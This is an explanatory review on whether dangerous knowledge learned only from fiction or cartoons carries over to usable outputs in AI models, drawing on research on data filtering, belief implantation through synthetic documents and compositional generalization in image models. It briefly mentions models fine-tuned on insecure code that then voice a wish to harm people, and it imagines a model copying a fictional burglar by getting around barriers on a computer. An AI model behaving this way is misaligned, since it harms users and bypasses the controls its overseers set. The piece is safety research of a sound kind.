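# Whether harmful knowledge learned only in stylized or fictional form becomes operational

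## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Generative AI models learn from text and pictures made by people. A good share of that material is fiction, some of it about dangerous subjects such as weapons, poisons and break-ins. Developers who want to keep a model from learning about such a subject can remove documents about it before training. Manuals and photographs are the obvious ones to remove, but novels, cartoons and games on the same subject may stay in. The question is whether a model that has seen a subject only in those forms can still produce something that works in the real world, such as a realistic image or a usable instruction, or can act on what it learned.

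As a harmless example, suppose a model has read about the pin tumbler lock, the kind in many front doors, only in detective novels. In the novels, a burglar works a thin tool into the keyhole, feels the pins give one after another and opens the door, but no character explains the mechanism for its own sake. Now a user asks the model how the lock works. The model might correctly work out that small pins stop the cylinder from turning until something lifts each one to the right height. It might repeat the novelists' mistakes and claim that a hairpin can open the lock in five seconds. Or it might write another burglary scene. Even a correct explanation might not enable the user to open a lock.

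### How a model comes to have read only the novels

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when it learns to predict words across an enormous body of general text. Novels have been part of that text from early on. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on about seven thousand of them, and *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites the journalist Alex Reisner's count that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction.

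To find out what novels add, Roland and So trained two copies of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in hidden words. Each copy was trained on two billion words, one entirely from Wikipedia and the other with a quarter from novels. On unseen novels, the second copy correctly predicted 66 percent of the hidden words, against 54 percent for the Wikipedia copy. On unseen Wikipedia articles, it did slightly worse overall (63 percent against 65) but better on pronouns and on words like "could", "know" and "say". Fiction seems to teach a model a good deal about how people talk and what they want from one another. Roland and So did not test for technical knowledge, which the lock question depends on.

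Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Researchers use it heavily because it costs far less than pretraining. In one common variant, synthetic document fine-tuning, they have a model write many documents that all imply the same fact or display the same behaviour, then train on those documents. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, generated about 40,000 such documents on some 4,000 subjects, telling the same story in different formats, such as a Reddit thread and a magazine piece.

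A data filter removes selected material from a model's training data. Most filtering isn't aimed at dangerous material. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, reduced 1.6 trillion tokens (word pieces) of crawled web text to 200 billion by clearing out junk and duplicates. A safety filter removes text on particular subjects. If it removed every instructional page on locks but kept the novels, it would produce the model in the example.

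A latent capability is an ability present in a model's weights that ordinary prompts do not bring out. For example, *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared models' accuracy on a direct test of grammatical knowledge with their accuracy when asked about the same grammar in a question. Accuracy was mostly higher on the direct test, which means the models had grammatical knowledge that they could not express in chat. A model that fails to explain the lock on request may likewise have learned more from the novels than its answers show.

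### A grid with an empty cell

Training data can be pictured as a grid, with subjects as rows and registers as columns. A register is the manner and purpose of a text, such as a novel, a manual or a forum post. For images, the columns are styles of depiction: photograph, sketch, painting and cartoon. The lock model's part of the grid looks like this.

| Subject | Novel | Encyclopedia article | Repair manual |
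|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle brake | in training | in training | in training |
| Door lock | in training | absent | absent |

Transfer means using something learned in one register or style in another. Here it would mean that the model writes the missing manual page on locks, using what the novels taught it about locks and what the bicycle pages taught it about writing a manual.

Wettig and colleagues built a grid of this kind for web text, with 24 topics as rows and 24 formats as columns, giving 576 cells. Fiction is treated as a format, not a topic. They instruct the labelling model to class a book excerpt about a first date under "Social Life", not "Literature", so a burglary scene would presumably go under crime. Creative writing makes up 1.9 percent of their corpus and tutorials 3.6 percent. Topic and format are nearly independent, with a normalised mutual information of about 0.10, where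 0 means no relation. With categories this broad, few cells are likely to be empty by accident. An empty cell has to come from a much narrower subject or from someone deliberately removing its documents.

Researchers who want to measure transfer deliberately keep one pairing of subject and style out of training, called a held-out combination, and then test the model on it. A failure on this test is hard to interpret unless the model has seen both the subject and the style in other pairings, as Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*. They trained small image generators on coloured shapes and made sure that every colour and every shape appeared somewhere in training. Otherwise, a failure on green triangles might only mean that the model had never seen green. The lock model's training data likewise needs to include some manuals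 on other subjects.

The share of other combinations seen in training also matters. When each shape had appeared in about two colours, Sethi and colleagues' models got around 40 percent of the held-out pairings right, and with six or more colours per shape they got all of them right. But broad coverage was not always enough. Models that had seen three quarters of all combinations of shape and number still drew the right shape only 10 percent of the time on the rest. These are toy pictures, very different from anything a filter would target.

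With real pictures, the empty cell might be an oil painting of your own dog, the example in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025). In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model that has seen photographs of cats and dogs, and sketches of cats, can cope with sketches of dogs. They tested CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. When they held out the sketches of certain classes but included clip art, paintings and other styles, CLIP recognised 28.1 percent of the missing sketches, compared with 44.3 percent when those sketches were in training and 19.5 percent when it trained on almost nothing but photographs. This suggests that transfer is a matter of degree, but the study tested recognition, and transfer from photographs to drawings. The worry about filters is that a model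 will generate photographic images of things it has seen only in drawings.

### Four things that might carry over

A model can learn several different things from a story about a lock. One is a visual subject. If a comic shows the lock cut open, an image model may later render it as a photograph. Another is a factual claim, such as a novel's mention that the lock has five pins. A third is a disposition, which is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it knows or is able to do. If the novel's hero breaks in wherever it suits him, a model given control of a computer may start getting around barriers in the same spirit. The last is a procedure, which the novel contains if it describes the burglar's hands motion by motion.

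The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing that something is true differs from knowing how to do something, and people can have one without the other. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) gives the example of a tennis player who can learn the technique of a serve as a set of rules and still need practice to hit one. Models can show the same gap. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) reports tests on a market game from economics, in which GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy about 30 percent of the time but carried it out in only one of 135 judgments. GPT-5-mini did better, and under one style of prompting it acted correctly as often as it described correctly, about a quarter of the time. Newer models have long overtaken both of these small ones, so the size of the gap is dated. But the ability to carry out a procedure, such as opening a lock, still has to be tested directly,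 because a quiz on how locks work doesn't measure it.

Facts and procedures also seem to come from different parts of the training data. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated which of five million pretraining documents most influenced two Cohere models' answers to 80 questions. For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the 500 most influential documents (for 55 percent of the questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger). For arithmetic and algebra questions it almost never did, and the models drew instead on documents that showed a similar method, often in formulas or code. A document that helped with one of these problems tended to help with others of the same type.

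Ruis and colleagues did not test whether this holds beyond school mathematics. If it does, filtering out the few documents that state a fact may keep a model from learning it, but the model might still learn a procedure without its manual, as long as enough manuals for similar jobs remained. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) suggests that this difference matters, because paragraphs of definitions and formulas in the prompt improved models' reasoning, but paragraphs of plans and checking strategies improved it more.

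The register of the training text affects which abilities a model gains. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained a series of small language models, each on web text of a single register. The model trained on how-to pages was among the best at physical reasoning and among the worst on tests of general knowledge. The model trained on "Narrative", which here means news and blogs, did well on social situations but barely beat guessing on hard science questions. The result does not directly apply to novels, but it does show that success at one kind of task is weak evidence of success at another.

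Models sometimes learn facts and behaviour in similar ways. Penman, summarising work by Mayne and colleagues, notes that fine-tuned models take on a claim even when the documents label it false, and take on misbehaviour even when it is labelled as forbidden. Establishing this parallel took separate experiments on facts and on behaviour.

### What "fictional" means

"Fictional" can describe a document's content or its form. A sober news report of an event that never happened presents invented content as fact, while a thriller whose lock works the way real locks do contains true content in a story. Most experiments use invented content, but the practical worry is about true content.

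In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) came close to the grid, although every register they used was nonfiction. They had GPT-4o make up events and write each one up in five styles, including a news article, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry. They avoided science fiction and fantasy so that the texts would resemble ordinary web pages. Then they left out one style, either news or blogs, and trained on the other four. Scores on multiple-choice questions about the events rose about as much as when every style was present. But scores also rose, a little less, on questions about events that the model had never trained on, so some of the gain must have come from general familiarity with the invented material rather than from facts carrying over between registers.

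Other experiments train models on false claims. Penman uses documents in which the singer Ed Sheeran wins the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues asked a Llama model to rate how synthetic their training documents looked. It rated most of them as highly synthetic, but still treated their claims as true after being trained on them.

Such findings may not apply to novels. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained 25 models, each on confident documents for a single false fact, and tested how well they told real things from fictional ones. The score for well-known fiction, such as Sherlock Holmes, fell only from 0.992 to 0.925, while the score for newly invented things, such as a made-up mineral, fell from 0.938 to 0.620.

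When the content is true, it may hardly matter whether the model treats Holmes as fictional. It can class the story as fiction and still learn how the lock works, particularly if the rest of its training data agrees with the story. A planted falsehood has to overcome what the model has already learned, so in that respect experiments with false claims probably understate what a novel could teach. In another respect they overstate it, because Penman's Sheeran corpus repeats its claim across ten thousand documents, while a novelist may mention the pins once. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on harmful content that appears only in fiction and then measured how useful that content is in the world.

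Asking a trained model to write fiction is a separate matter. A user who requests a burglary scene to get a working method is testing what the model will disclose, and the model may have learned that method from a manual. *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024) tested whether nine models could keep truth and fiction apart well enough to write stories, since an author keeps some of the real world and changes the rest. Harry Potter's world, for example, has magic but also schools and friendship. The lock question is about what a model learns from stories, and this mixture makes that learning difficult because novels seldom mark which parts are real.

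### From a mention to an open door

An output is operational if it is correct, complete and specific enough for someone to act on, or if the model carries it out itself. Outputs can fall short of this to varying degrees.

| Degree | What the model supplies | For the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | The name of the thing or the act | The burglar picked the lock |
| Principle | A correct account of why it works | The pins must all reach a certain height |
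| Outline | The main steps in order | Turn the cylinder lightly, then lift the pins |
| Instructions | Every step, with tools and remedies for errors | Which tool, how much force, what to do about a stuck pin |
| Result | Success, by a user or by the model | The door opens |

Only the last two rows count as operational, and detail alone is not enough to put an answer there. A page of exact but wrong measurements is less useful to a burglar than a correct principle. Images become operational in fewer steps, because a realistic picture is already the finished product, not instructions that someone has to carry out.

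Whether instructions are operational depends partly on who uses them. *From Execution to Capability* (2026) gave two models of different sizes the same written procedures for scientific computing problems. On problems held back for testing, the model with 27 billion parameters went from solving 3.3 percent to 13.3 percent. Across the whole comparison, the model with 9 billion parameters had no matching gain in accuracy on the main problems. The procedures were therefore operational for the larger model but not the smaller one. Likewise, a novel's description of lockpicking might be enough for a locksmith to work from, even if a beginner would need more detail.

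## Three answers and the reasons for them

There are three plausible answers to whether the lock model can use what it learned from its novels. The content answer is that it can, because a model stores what it learns about locks separately from the register it learned it in. The source answer is that it mostly can't, because the model keeps claims from novels separate from claims from manuals. The detail answer is that it depends on whether the novelists wrote down the steps, and the form hardly matters. No single author argues for any of these answers as stated here. Each combines the work of people who address part of it, often while studying something else, such as translation or how models store birthdays.

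### Content carries over

A language model has a limited number of weights, so it predicts text better if what it learns in one place helps in many others. In Wettig and colleagues' grid of 24 topics and 24 formats, a model would have 576 things to learn if it learned every pairing separately, but only 48 if it learned topics and formats separately and combined them as needed. Training favors the second approach because each page about locks then improves the model's predictions on every other page about locks, whatever the format.

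*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a general version of this argument. A representation is the list of numbers a model uses to encode an input. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks at once than for one, so models trained on more tasks have less room to differ. Huh and colleagues conjecture that such models converge on a shared model of the world behind the data. For example, a photograph and its caption come from the same scene, so a good model of either has to recover something about that scene.

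To test this, they compared language models with separately trained vision models. They took pictures and captions from Wikipedia and found which other pictures a vision model placed closest to each picture. Then they checked whether a language model also placed the matching captions close together. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its groupings agreed with the vision model's. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues mathematically for a similar convergence, provided the tasks together cover all the ways the underlying data can vary.

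Translation is probably the closest parallel to moving a subject between registers. Anthropic, which develops Claude, asked the model for the opposite of "small" in several languages and examined its features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. The same features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time, and Claude answered in the language of the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did.

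*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found much the same arrangement in models trained on different mixtures of languages. A small set of features in the final layers helped determine the output language, and intervening on them could suppress one language and substitute another. If register works like language, a similar switch could let a model restate what it learned from a burglary scene as instructions in a manual.

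There is also some support from image models. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) reports that small image generators correctly drew concept combinations that were missing from their training data. Sethi and colleagues found that the number of different combinations in training mattered more than the number of pictures.

For text, models may even learn facts better from varied prose. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on invented events, structured lists of the facts improved answers to questions about those events less than the news stories, blog posts and other documents did. But the lists made a smaller dataset, which the models went through more often, so the models may have memorised the wording instead of the facts.

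The argument has a gap when applied to the lock. Training rewards a shared representation of Paris because Paris appears in both English and French, and in guidebooks as well as novels. The lock appears only in novels, so nothing in training directly rewards the model for being able to use what novels say about its pins when writing a manual. That ability would have to be a by-product of what the model learned from bicycles and everything else.

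### Learning depends on the source

Prediction also rewards a model for working out what kind of text it is predicting. A hairpin opens a lock in five seconds in a thriller, but not in a locksmith's manual. A model that averaged the two would predict both badly, so it does better to learn that hairpins work in thrillers. When someone asks it a practical question about locks, it may then leave out the hairpin, and perhaps also accurate details it learned from thrillers, such as the pins inside the lock.

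Models can tell famous fiction from fact, as the near-perfect scores in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* showed. Telling sources apart can also affect what a model stores. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) trained language models from scratch on generated biographies of made-up people and estimated how much of the information each model had stored. When the researchers mixed in seven parts of junk to one part of useful text, the models' capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of twenty. When they also put the same marker at the start of every useful document, much as a web address shows that a page comes from Wikipedia, capacity fell only by a factor of two, although nobody had told the models what the marker meant.

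The opening lines of a novel might work as the opposite kind of marker, making models store less of what follows. But a source can be worth storing without being true. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) look at truth more directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They say a model internalises a statement if it treats the statement as true when answering related questions. For example, a model that has internalised "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" will tell a tourist who wants to see the tower to go to Rome.

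They expect a Wikipedia article to help a model predict more of its other training text than a 4chan post would. In their experiments on toy data, models internalised more from a source whose earlier statements had agreed with the rest of the data. Novels are hard to classify by this standard because their characters are invented but their everyday details, such as how doors work, are mostly accurate.

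The source that matters for behaviour may be the character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users talk to. On this view, each further training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

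They point to experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and in unrelated conversations the models then expressed a wish to harm people. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the models no longer did this, even though the code was essentially the same. Training on a novel about a burglar should likewise not change the Assistant's behaviour, as long as nothing in training suggests that the Assistant is like the burglar.

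Even if the source answer is right, the protection is limited. A model that associates the burglar's technique with fiction has still learned it, possibly as a latent capability that a user could draw out by asking for a burglary scene.

### Detail decides

The detail answer holds that developers should judge a text by what it explains. Someone who wants to open a door, for example, needs to know which tool to use and how hard to press. If none of the novels includes these details, the model can't have learned them there, however easily it moves between registers. If one of them does, that passage is an instruction even though it is part of a story.

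Huh and colleagues acknowledge a limit to their hypothesis. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, so models that learn from different views of the world may never fully agree. A detective novel similarly leaves out most of the information about a lock.

Some evidence suggests that form matters less than clarity. *Believe It or Not* tested several altered versions of documents written to implant a false fact. One replaced the invented experts and institutions with famous ones, another removed all affiliations, and another put the technical language into layman's terms. None of these changes strongly affected what the models learned, and making the documents more realistic also had little effect.

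Models learned more when the documents agreed with one another and directly supported the claim, although the researchers had difficulty determining exactly what made the difference. Most novels would be weak in both respects. Novelists contradict one another about how locks work, and few explain what the pins do.

A few sentences can be enough for a model to learn from, though. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the early language model GPT-2 could produce basic French after training on English documents, some of which happened to contain a little French. They take this as a reason to filter individual words instead of whole documents. It is also a reason to worry about a 400-page novel with three accurate sentences on lockpicking.

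A single novel may not repeat a detail often enough for a model to learn it. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored half as much knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in training as when it appeared 1,000 times. A measurement mentioned once in one novel appears far less often than that.

*On excluding dangerous information from training*, a forum post by someone with a background in cybersecurity, chooses what to remove by its technical content, regardless of genre. Its list includes specific software vulnerabilities, techniques for exploiting them and, more debatably, technical details of real attacks. This test would presumably exclude a thriller that explained a working exploit but allow one that depicted hacking without technical detail.

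### Could a model fill the gaps itself?

The detail answer assumes that a step missing from the novels will also be missing from the model's output. A forum commenter disputed this kind of assumption after *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) showed that filtering text on biological threats out of pretraining lowered models' scores on the subject to near chance.

The comment appears in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), a running thread by the study's first author. The commenter argued that a filtered model may have no answer to a question about building a bomb, but a user could describe what the device does and let the model work out the rest from physics. Pieces of the removed knowledge might also survive in other training data, including news articles and fiction that mention bombs. In the commenter's view, the only sure prevention would be to remove physics and chemistry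 altogether or make the model worse at reasoning, because it would rebuild the dangerous knowledge with the same abilities that make it useful elsewhere.

For the lock, the model might combine a novel's description of the pins with a physics textbook's explanation of springs, then write up the result in the style of a bicycle manual.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests a simple form of this. The researchers gave five well-known cities meaningless labels, such as City 50337 for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the distances and directions between these and other cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no document revealed which city was which. Afterwards, the models named the right city 56 percent of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They also often picked out a typical food from that city. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

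But the models already knew about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it. A model that rebuilds a filtered procedure has no existing knowledge of the whole procedure to connect the pieces to. In another task, which is a little closer to this case, the models saw only the inputs and outputs of an arithmetic rule and had to write the rule down. They could do it for simple rules, such as adding 14, but struggled with more complex ones. The researchers thought it unlikely that models of the time could do this in cases that matter for safety, where the reasoning would be much harder. Current models reason far better than GPT-4 did, so this is no longer much reassurance.

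The usual reply is that filtering makes the knowledge harder to rebuild. According to *On excluding dangerous information from training*, a filtered model would have to look the knowledge up or be capable enough to invent it. A malicious user would have to train an advanced model, or obtain the weights of an existing one and fine-tune it, which takes skill, money and time. The post does not claim that filtering removes the risk.

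Rathi and Radford measured how much filtering hinders learning, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. After they filtered out medical words, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents instead, the figure was about one thirtieth. These figures apply to learning medicine from the text left after filtering. Working out a missing step when a user asks for it may be easier or harder.

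The effort required will also fall as models improve. O'Brien wrote in autumn 2026 that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't keep working. Fiction probably reduces the effort a little further, because a model can learn from it that something exists, what people call it and roughly how it works. How much detail makes a novel unsafe would then depend on the model, since a strong one might need only an outline where a weak one would need every step.

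### Where the answers part

The three answers predict different results on four points that researchers can test.

| Point | Content answer | Source answer | Detail answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out combinations in images | A subject seen only in drawings comes out as a convincing photograph | The subject keeps its drawn look | The photograph is right where the drawings were informative and wrong elsewhere |
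| Claims marked as fiction | The model believes them anyway | The model treats them as part of a story | The model believes them if they are direct and consistent |
| Behaviour copied from characters | The model copies all kinds of characters | The model copies mainly characters that resemble the Assistant | No firm prediction |
| Completeness of fictional detail | The model fills some gaps from similar subjects | Even complete steps stay out of practical answers | The output is about as complete as the fiction |

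For images, the content and detail answers differ over what a drawing leaves out. A cartoon lock may have the right outline but no scratches or metallic sheen. The model can learn those from photographs of other metal objects, so a convincing photograph of a lock would be weak evidence against the detail answer. A better test would use a subject whose real surface is hard to guess from its outline.

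Tests of belief mainly cast doubt on the source answer. Penman found that models fine-tuned on documents explicitly marked as fictional identified the claims as fictional only about 9 percent of the time. The content and detail answers both imply that the label will make little difference, so this result can't show which of them is right.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests which characters' behaviour a model copies. In its stories, helpful characters start talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something, and dismissive characters talk about crows. The researchers fine-tune a model on both kinds of story and then tell it not to do something in an ordinary chat. The content answer gives no reason to expect more bees than crows. The source answer predicts more bees because the helpful characters are more like the Assistant, and the model did talk about bees more often. The researchers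 also note a difficulty for the persona account, because the Assistant copied the characters even though all of them were human. The detail answer is about procedures, and a disposition can carry over without them.

To test whether completeness matters, researchers could train one model on novels that describe every step of opening a lock and another on the same novels with a crucial step cut out. If the detail answer is right, only the first model will give working instructions. If the content answer is right, the second may give them too, by inferring the missing step from a similar mechanism. If the source answer is right, neither will explain the method when a user asks a practical question, but the first may describe it correctly when the user asks for a story.

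## Image models: whether a subject learned in one style appears in another

Suppose an image model has seen saxophones only in cartoons, but has seen photographs of thousands of other things, including trumpets. If a user asks for a photograph of a saxophone, the model might produce a convincing one, a cartoon saxophone in a photographed room, or a trumpet. No one seems to have published this test on a realistic image generator. The closest evidence comes from generators trained on simple shapes and from image-recognition models.

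### How a generator combines a subject and a style

Many text-to-image systems are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the prompt steering each step. Each correction follows an estimate of the score, the direction in which the noisy picture would become more probable given the prompt:

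score = ∇ log p(picture | prompt)

To generate the saxophone photograph, the model must compute a score for a pairing it never trained on. It could do this if "saxophone" mainly controlled the object's outline and parts while "photograph" mainly controlled texture and light, because each word could then have its usual effect in the new combination.

Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, gives this idea an exact form. Suppose a prompt contains several conditions, and each one controls its own part of the picture without affecting the others. The probability of the picture is then a product:

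p(picture | c₁, c₂, …) = p × p(part 1 | c₁) × p(part 2 | c₂) × …

A model that has learned the factors separately can multiply factors that never occurred together. Bradley proved that pictures have this structure exactly when the score for each part depends only on that part and its own condition. Objects in different places nearly meet this requirement, but styles don't, because a word like "watercolor" changes every pixel. For styles, the model would instead need some internal features that respond to style and others that respond to content.

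A model may not learn this separation even when its training data could support it. Bradley trained models on computer-rendered scenes of one to three objects, labelled with the objects' positions, and then asked for scenes with more objects. Three of the models differed only in the format of their labels. The model whose labels marked every object on a grid could place up to seven objects. The one whose labels listed coordinates stopped at three, and the one whose labels marked a single random object on the grid stopped at two. When Bradley rebuilt this last model so that each region of the image depended only on nearby pixels and positions, it could place up to nine.

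Bradley also examined SDXL, a large text-to-image model, and found signs of the same separation in its internal features, though mostly not in its pixels. This gives some reason to expect that SDXL can put familiar subjects into new styles. That ability is hard to confirm by prompting, because if SDXL produces a picture of a cat eating sushi, the training set may have contained one.

Another way to fill the gap is arithmetic on the scores. If subject and style act independently, then roughly:

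photographed saxophone ∝ cartoon saxophone × photographed trumpet ÷ cartoon trumpet

Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, so a program can add the first two scores and subtract the third at each step. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, argue that ordinary diffusion models often can't do this well. A photograph of a saxophone would be a very improbable cartoon, so the model was barely trained to estimate the cartoon score for images like it. In their experiments, errors in these estimates did more damage than the approximations in the sampling method, and a recent technique for correcting those approximations made the pictures worse.

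Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that, in some settings where the target looks unlike typical examples of any of its ingredients, no technique applied after training can efficiently produce the right pictures. It is unclear how badly this would affect pictures of the saxophone, since the training set contains plenty of photographs of brass instruments.

### Why combined skills appear late

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Maya Okawa and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether an image model can produce combinations of features missing from its training data. Each picture showed one object, either a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. They arranged the eight combinations in a concept graph, where a line joins any two that differ in only one feature. A large red circle is one step from a large blue circle and three steps from a small blue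 triangle.

They trained a diffusion model on four of the combinations. Three of the combinations left out were one step from something in training, and the small blue triangle was two steps away. The model learned rough shapes and sizes within four passes through the data, but until about the tenth pass it drew nearly everything in red, the most common colour in training. Around the twentieth pass, it began to get blue right in the combinations one step away. It suddenly learned to draw the small blue triangle at around the fortieth pass.

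Okawa and colleagues attribute the delay to the way success rates multiply. A picture of a small blue triangle is correct only if its size, colour and shape are all correct. If a picture needs four independent skills and each succeeds half the time, all four succeed together about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). If each succeeds 90 percent of the time, all four succeed together about 66 percent of the time. Steady progress on the separate skills therefore looks like a new ability appearing suddenly.

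Their toy model describes the timing. If a model has probability p of acquiring each of n skills at every training step, and never forgets one, then the probability that it has all of them after t steps is:

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

If p is 0.1, the model needs 22 steps for a 90 percent chance of having one particular skill and 35 steps for a 90 percent chance of having four. Each additional required skill adds fewer steps than the one before.

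This makes a failed test weak evidence about later models. A model that gets each of the saxophone's outline, keys, metal and lighting right half the time will rarely produce a good photograph, but a moderately better model may produce one most of the time. A single weak skill can also prevent a correct image, as colour did for the small blue triangle.

Okawa and colleagues also varied how many pictures of one combination the training set contained, from none to 300. The model learned to change an object's colour after about ten pictures. Changing its shape took more, and the model made little progress until the count passed a threshold. The researchers suggest that a filter for sensitive images might therefore work even if it misses some.

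In the result most relevant to the saxophone, Okawa and colleagues trained a model on combinations that were not all neighbours on the graph. The model came to associate smallness with triangles, and it drew a small triangle when asked for a small circle. Fine-tuning on the missing combinations did not fix this, and in some cases it overwrote what the model had already learned.

If every saxophone in the training data is a cartoon, the model has little direct evidence that the style is separate from the subject. Okawa and colleagues found a similar problem in a large model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, when they prompted it for animals in unusual colours. It could recolour lizards and goldfish, but for pandas it changed the background or the lighting instead, probably because its training data included hardly any pandas in other colours.

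The researchers repeated part of the work on photographs of faces, using gender, smiling and hair colour as the three properties. The model again tended to learn combinations later when they were further from the training data, with one exception that the researchers attributed to a gender imbalance in the photographs. They also warn against applying their conclusions directly to large modern generators.

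### How many combinations the model has seen

Sethi and colleagues examined the training data more closely in 2026. They drew simple objects on a 64-by-64-pixel canvas and used software, rather than people, to measure size, position, rotation, count, shape and colour in the models' output. For each pair of properties, they trained on about 25, 50 or 75 percent of the possible combinations and tested the models on the rest.

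| Properties combined | Property scored | 25% of combinations seen | 50% seen | 75% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100% |
| Position and size | Size | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Colour and count | Count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

In these tests, models trained on more combinations were also trained on more pictures. To separate the two effects, Sethi and colleagues ran another experiment on colour and shape with the training total fixed at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 pictures. Accuracy on combinations left out of training still rose as more combinations were included, even though each had fewer pictures. Adding pictures of combinations already included did not consistently improve accuracy.

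Shape and count was the only pair where neither property improved with coverage. Most of the pictures showed touching objects, which the measuring software merged into one. Some of the low score therefore reflects spacing rather than an inability to draw the shape.

An ordinary web dataset has photographs of almost everything, so a model trained on it should know the photographic style well. Only its coverage of saxophones is limited. Sethi and colleagues' models drew a shape in a missing colour more reliably when they had seen that shape in more colours. By analogy, a model is more likely to produce a photographic image of a saxophone if it has seen saxophones in cartoons, sketches and oil paintings than if it has seen them only in cartoons. This inference from coloured shapes may not hold, because a style changes far more of a picture than a colour does.

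A model that has never seen photographs would face a harder problem, because it would have to go beyond the range of its training. Sethi and colleagues trained a model on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. It could draw circles with a radius of 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. Another model's accuracy on size fell to 8.9 percent when it was asked for a position outside its trained range, even though the sizes were familiar.

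They also tested eight existing text-to-image models on size, position, rotation and count. None followed the requested size, and the best got the count right 58 percent of the time. Large training sets evidently don't guarantee control over even simple properties.

### Recognising a subject in an unfamiliar style

*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) cites research from 1988 which found that people can recognise a scene in a line drawing as quickly and accurately as in a photograph. Earlier networks trained on photographs had done badly on drawings. CLIP, the model that matches images to captions, did well enough that it at first seemed to come close to human ability.

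The explanation may be that CLIP had seen many drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) trained a classifier to sort LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, into natural images and renditions. They counted a picture as natural if it preserved fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches and cartoons. They kept only the clearest cases, which were 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition).

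A CLIP model trained on LAION-Natural correctly identified 39.7 percent of natural test images but only 17.8 percent of renditions. Replacing 13 million of its training images with renditions raised its accuracy on renditions to 40.8 percent and barely changed its accuracy on natural images. Adding more natural images did not solve the problem, since across training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, models trained only on natural images were about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition tests as models trained on the same number of unsorted images.

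The photographs still helped indirectly, since models that had seen more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on drawings. What they learned about the subjects from photographs seems to have made learning from drawings easier, but they still needed some drawings in training.

Kempf and colleagues left particular subjects in particular styles out of the training data, which is closer to the saxophone problem. They chose 15 subjects, including penguins, pizzas and saxophones, and tested CLIP on pictures of them in one style at a time. The model had to pick the right name from a list of 345. Every version was trained on photographs of the subjects, and the training sets for each tested style were similar in size.

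| Style tested | Photographs only | Photographs and the other styles | Photographs and the tested style, without the 15 subjects | All styles, but the tested style without the 15 subjects | All styles, including the 15 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 20.3% | 27.4% | 17.1% | 27.6% | 36.6% |
| Infographics | 11.8% | 13.6% | 10.8% | 12.7% | 18.8% |
| Paintings | 34.1% | 33.8% | 31.4% | 34.6% | 41.8% |
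| Quick doodles | 0.8% | 4.8% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 51.5% |
| Sketches | 19.5% | 30.1% | 19.2% | 28.1% | 44.3% |

Training on the subjects in various other styles improved accuracy on clip art and sketches a good deal. Still, in every row, models trained on the subjects in the tested style were more accurate than those that weren't. Similar styles helped most. Clip art and paintings improved accuracy on sketches the most, while infographics and doodles helped little or slightly lowered accuracy.

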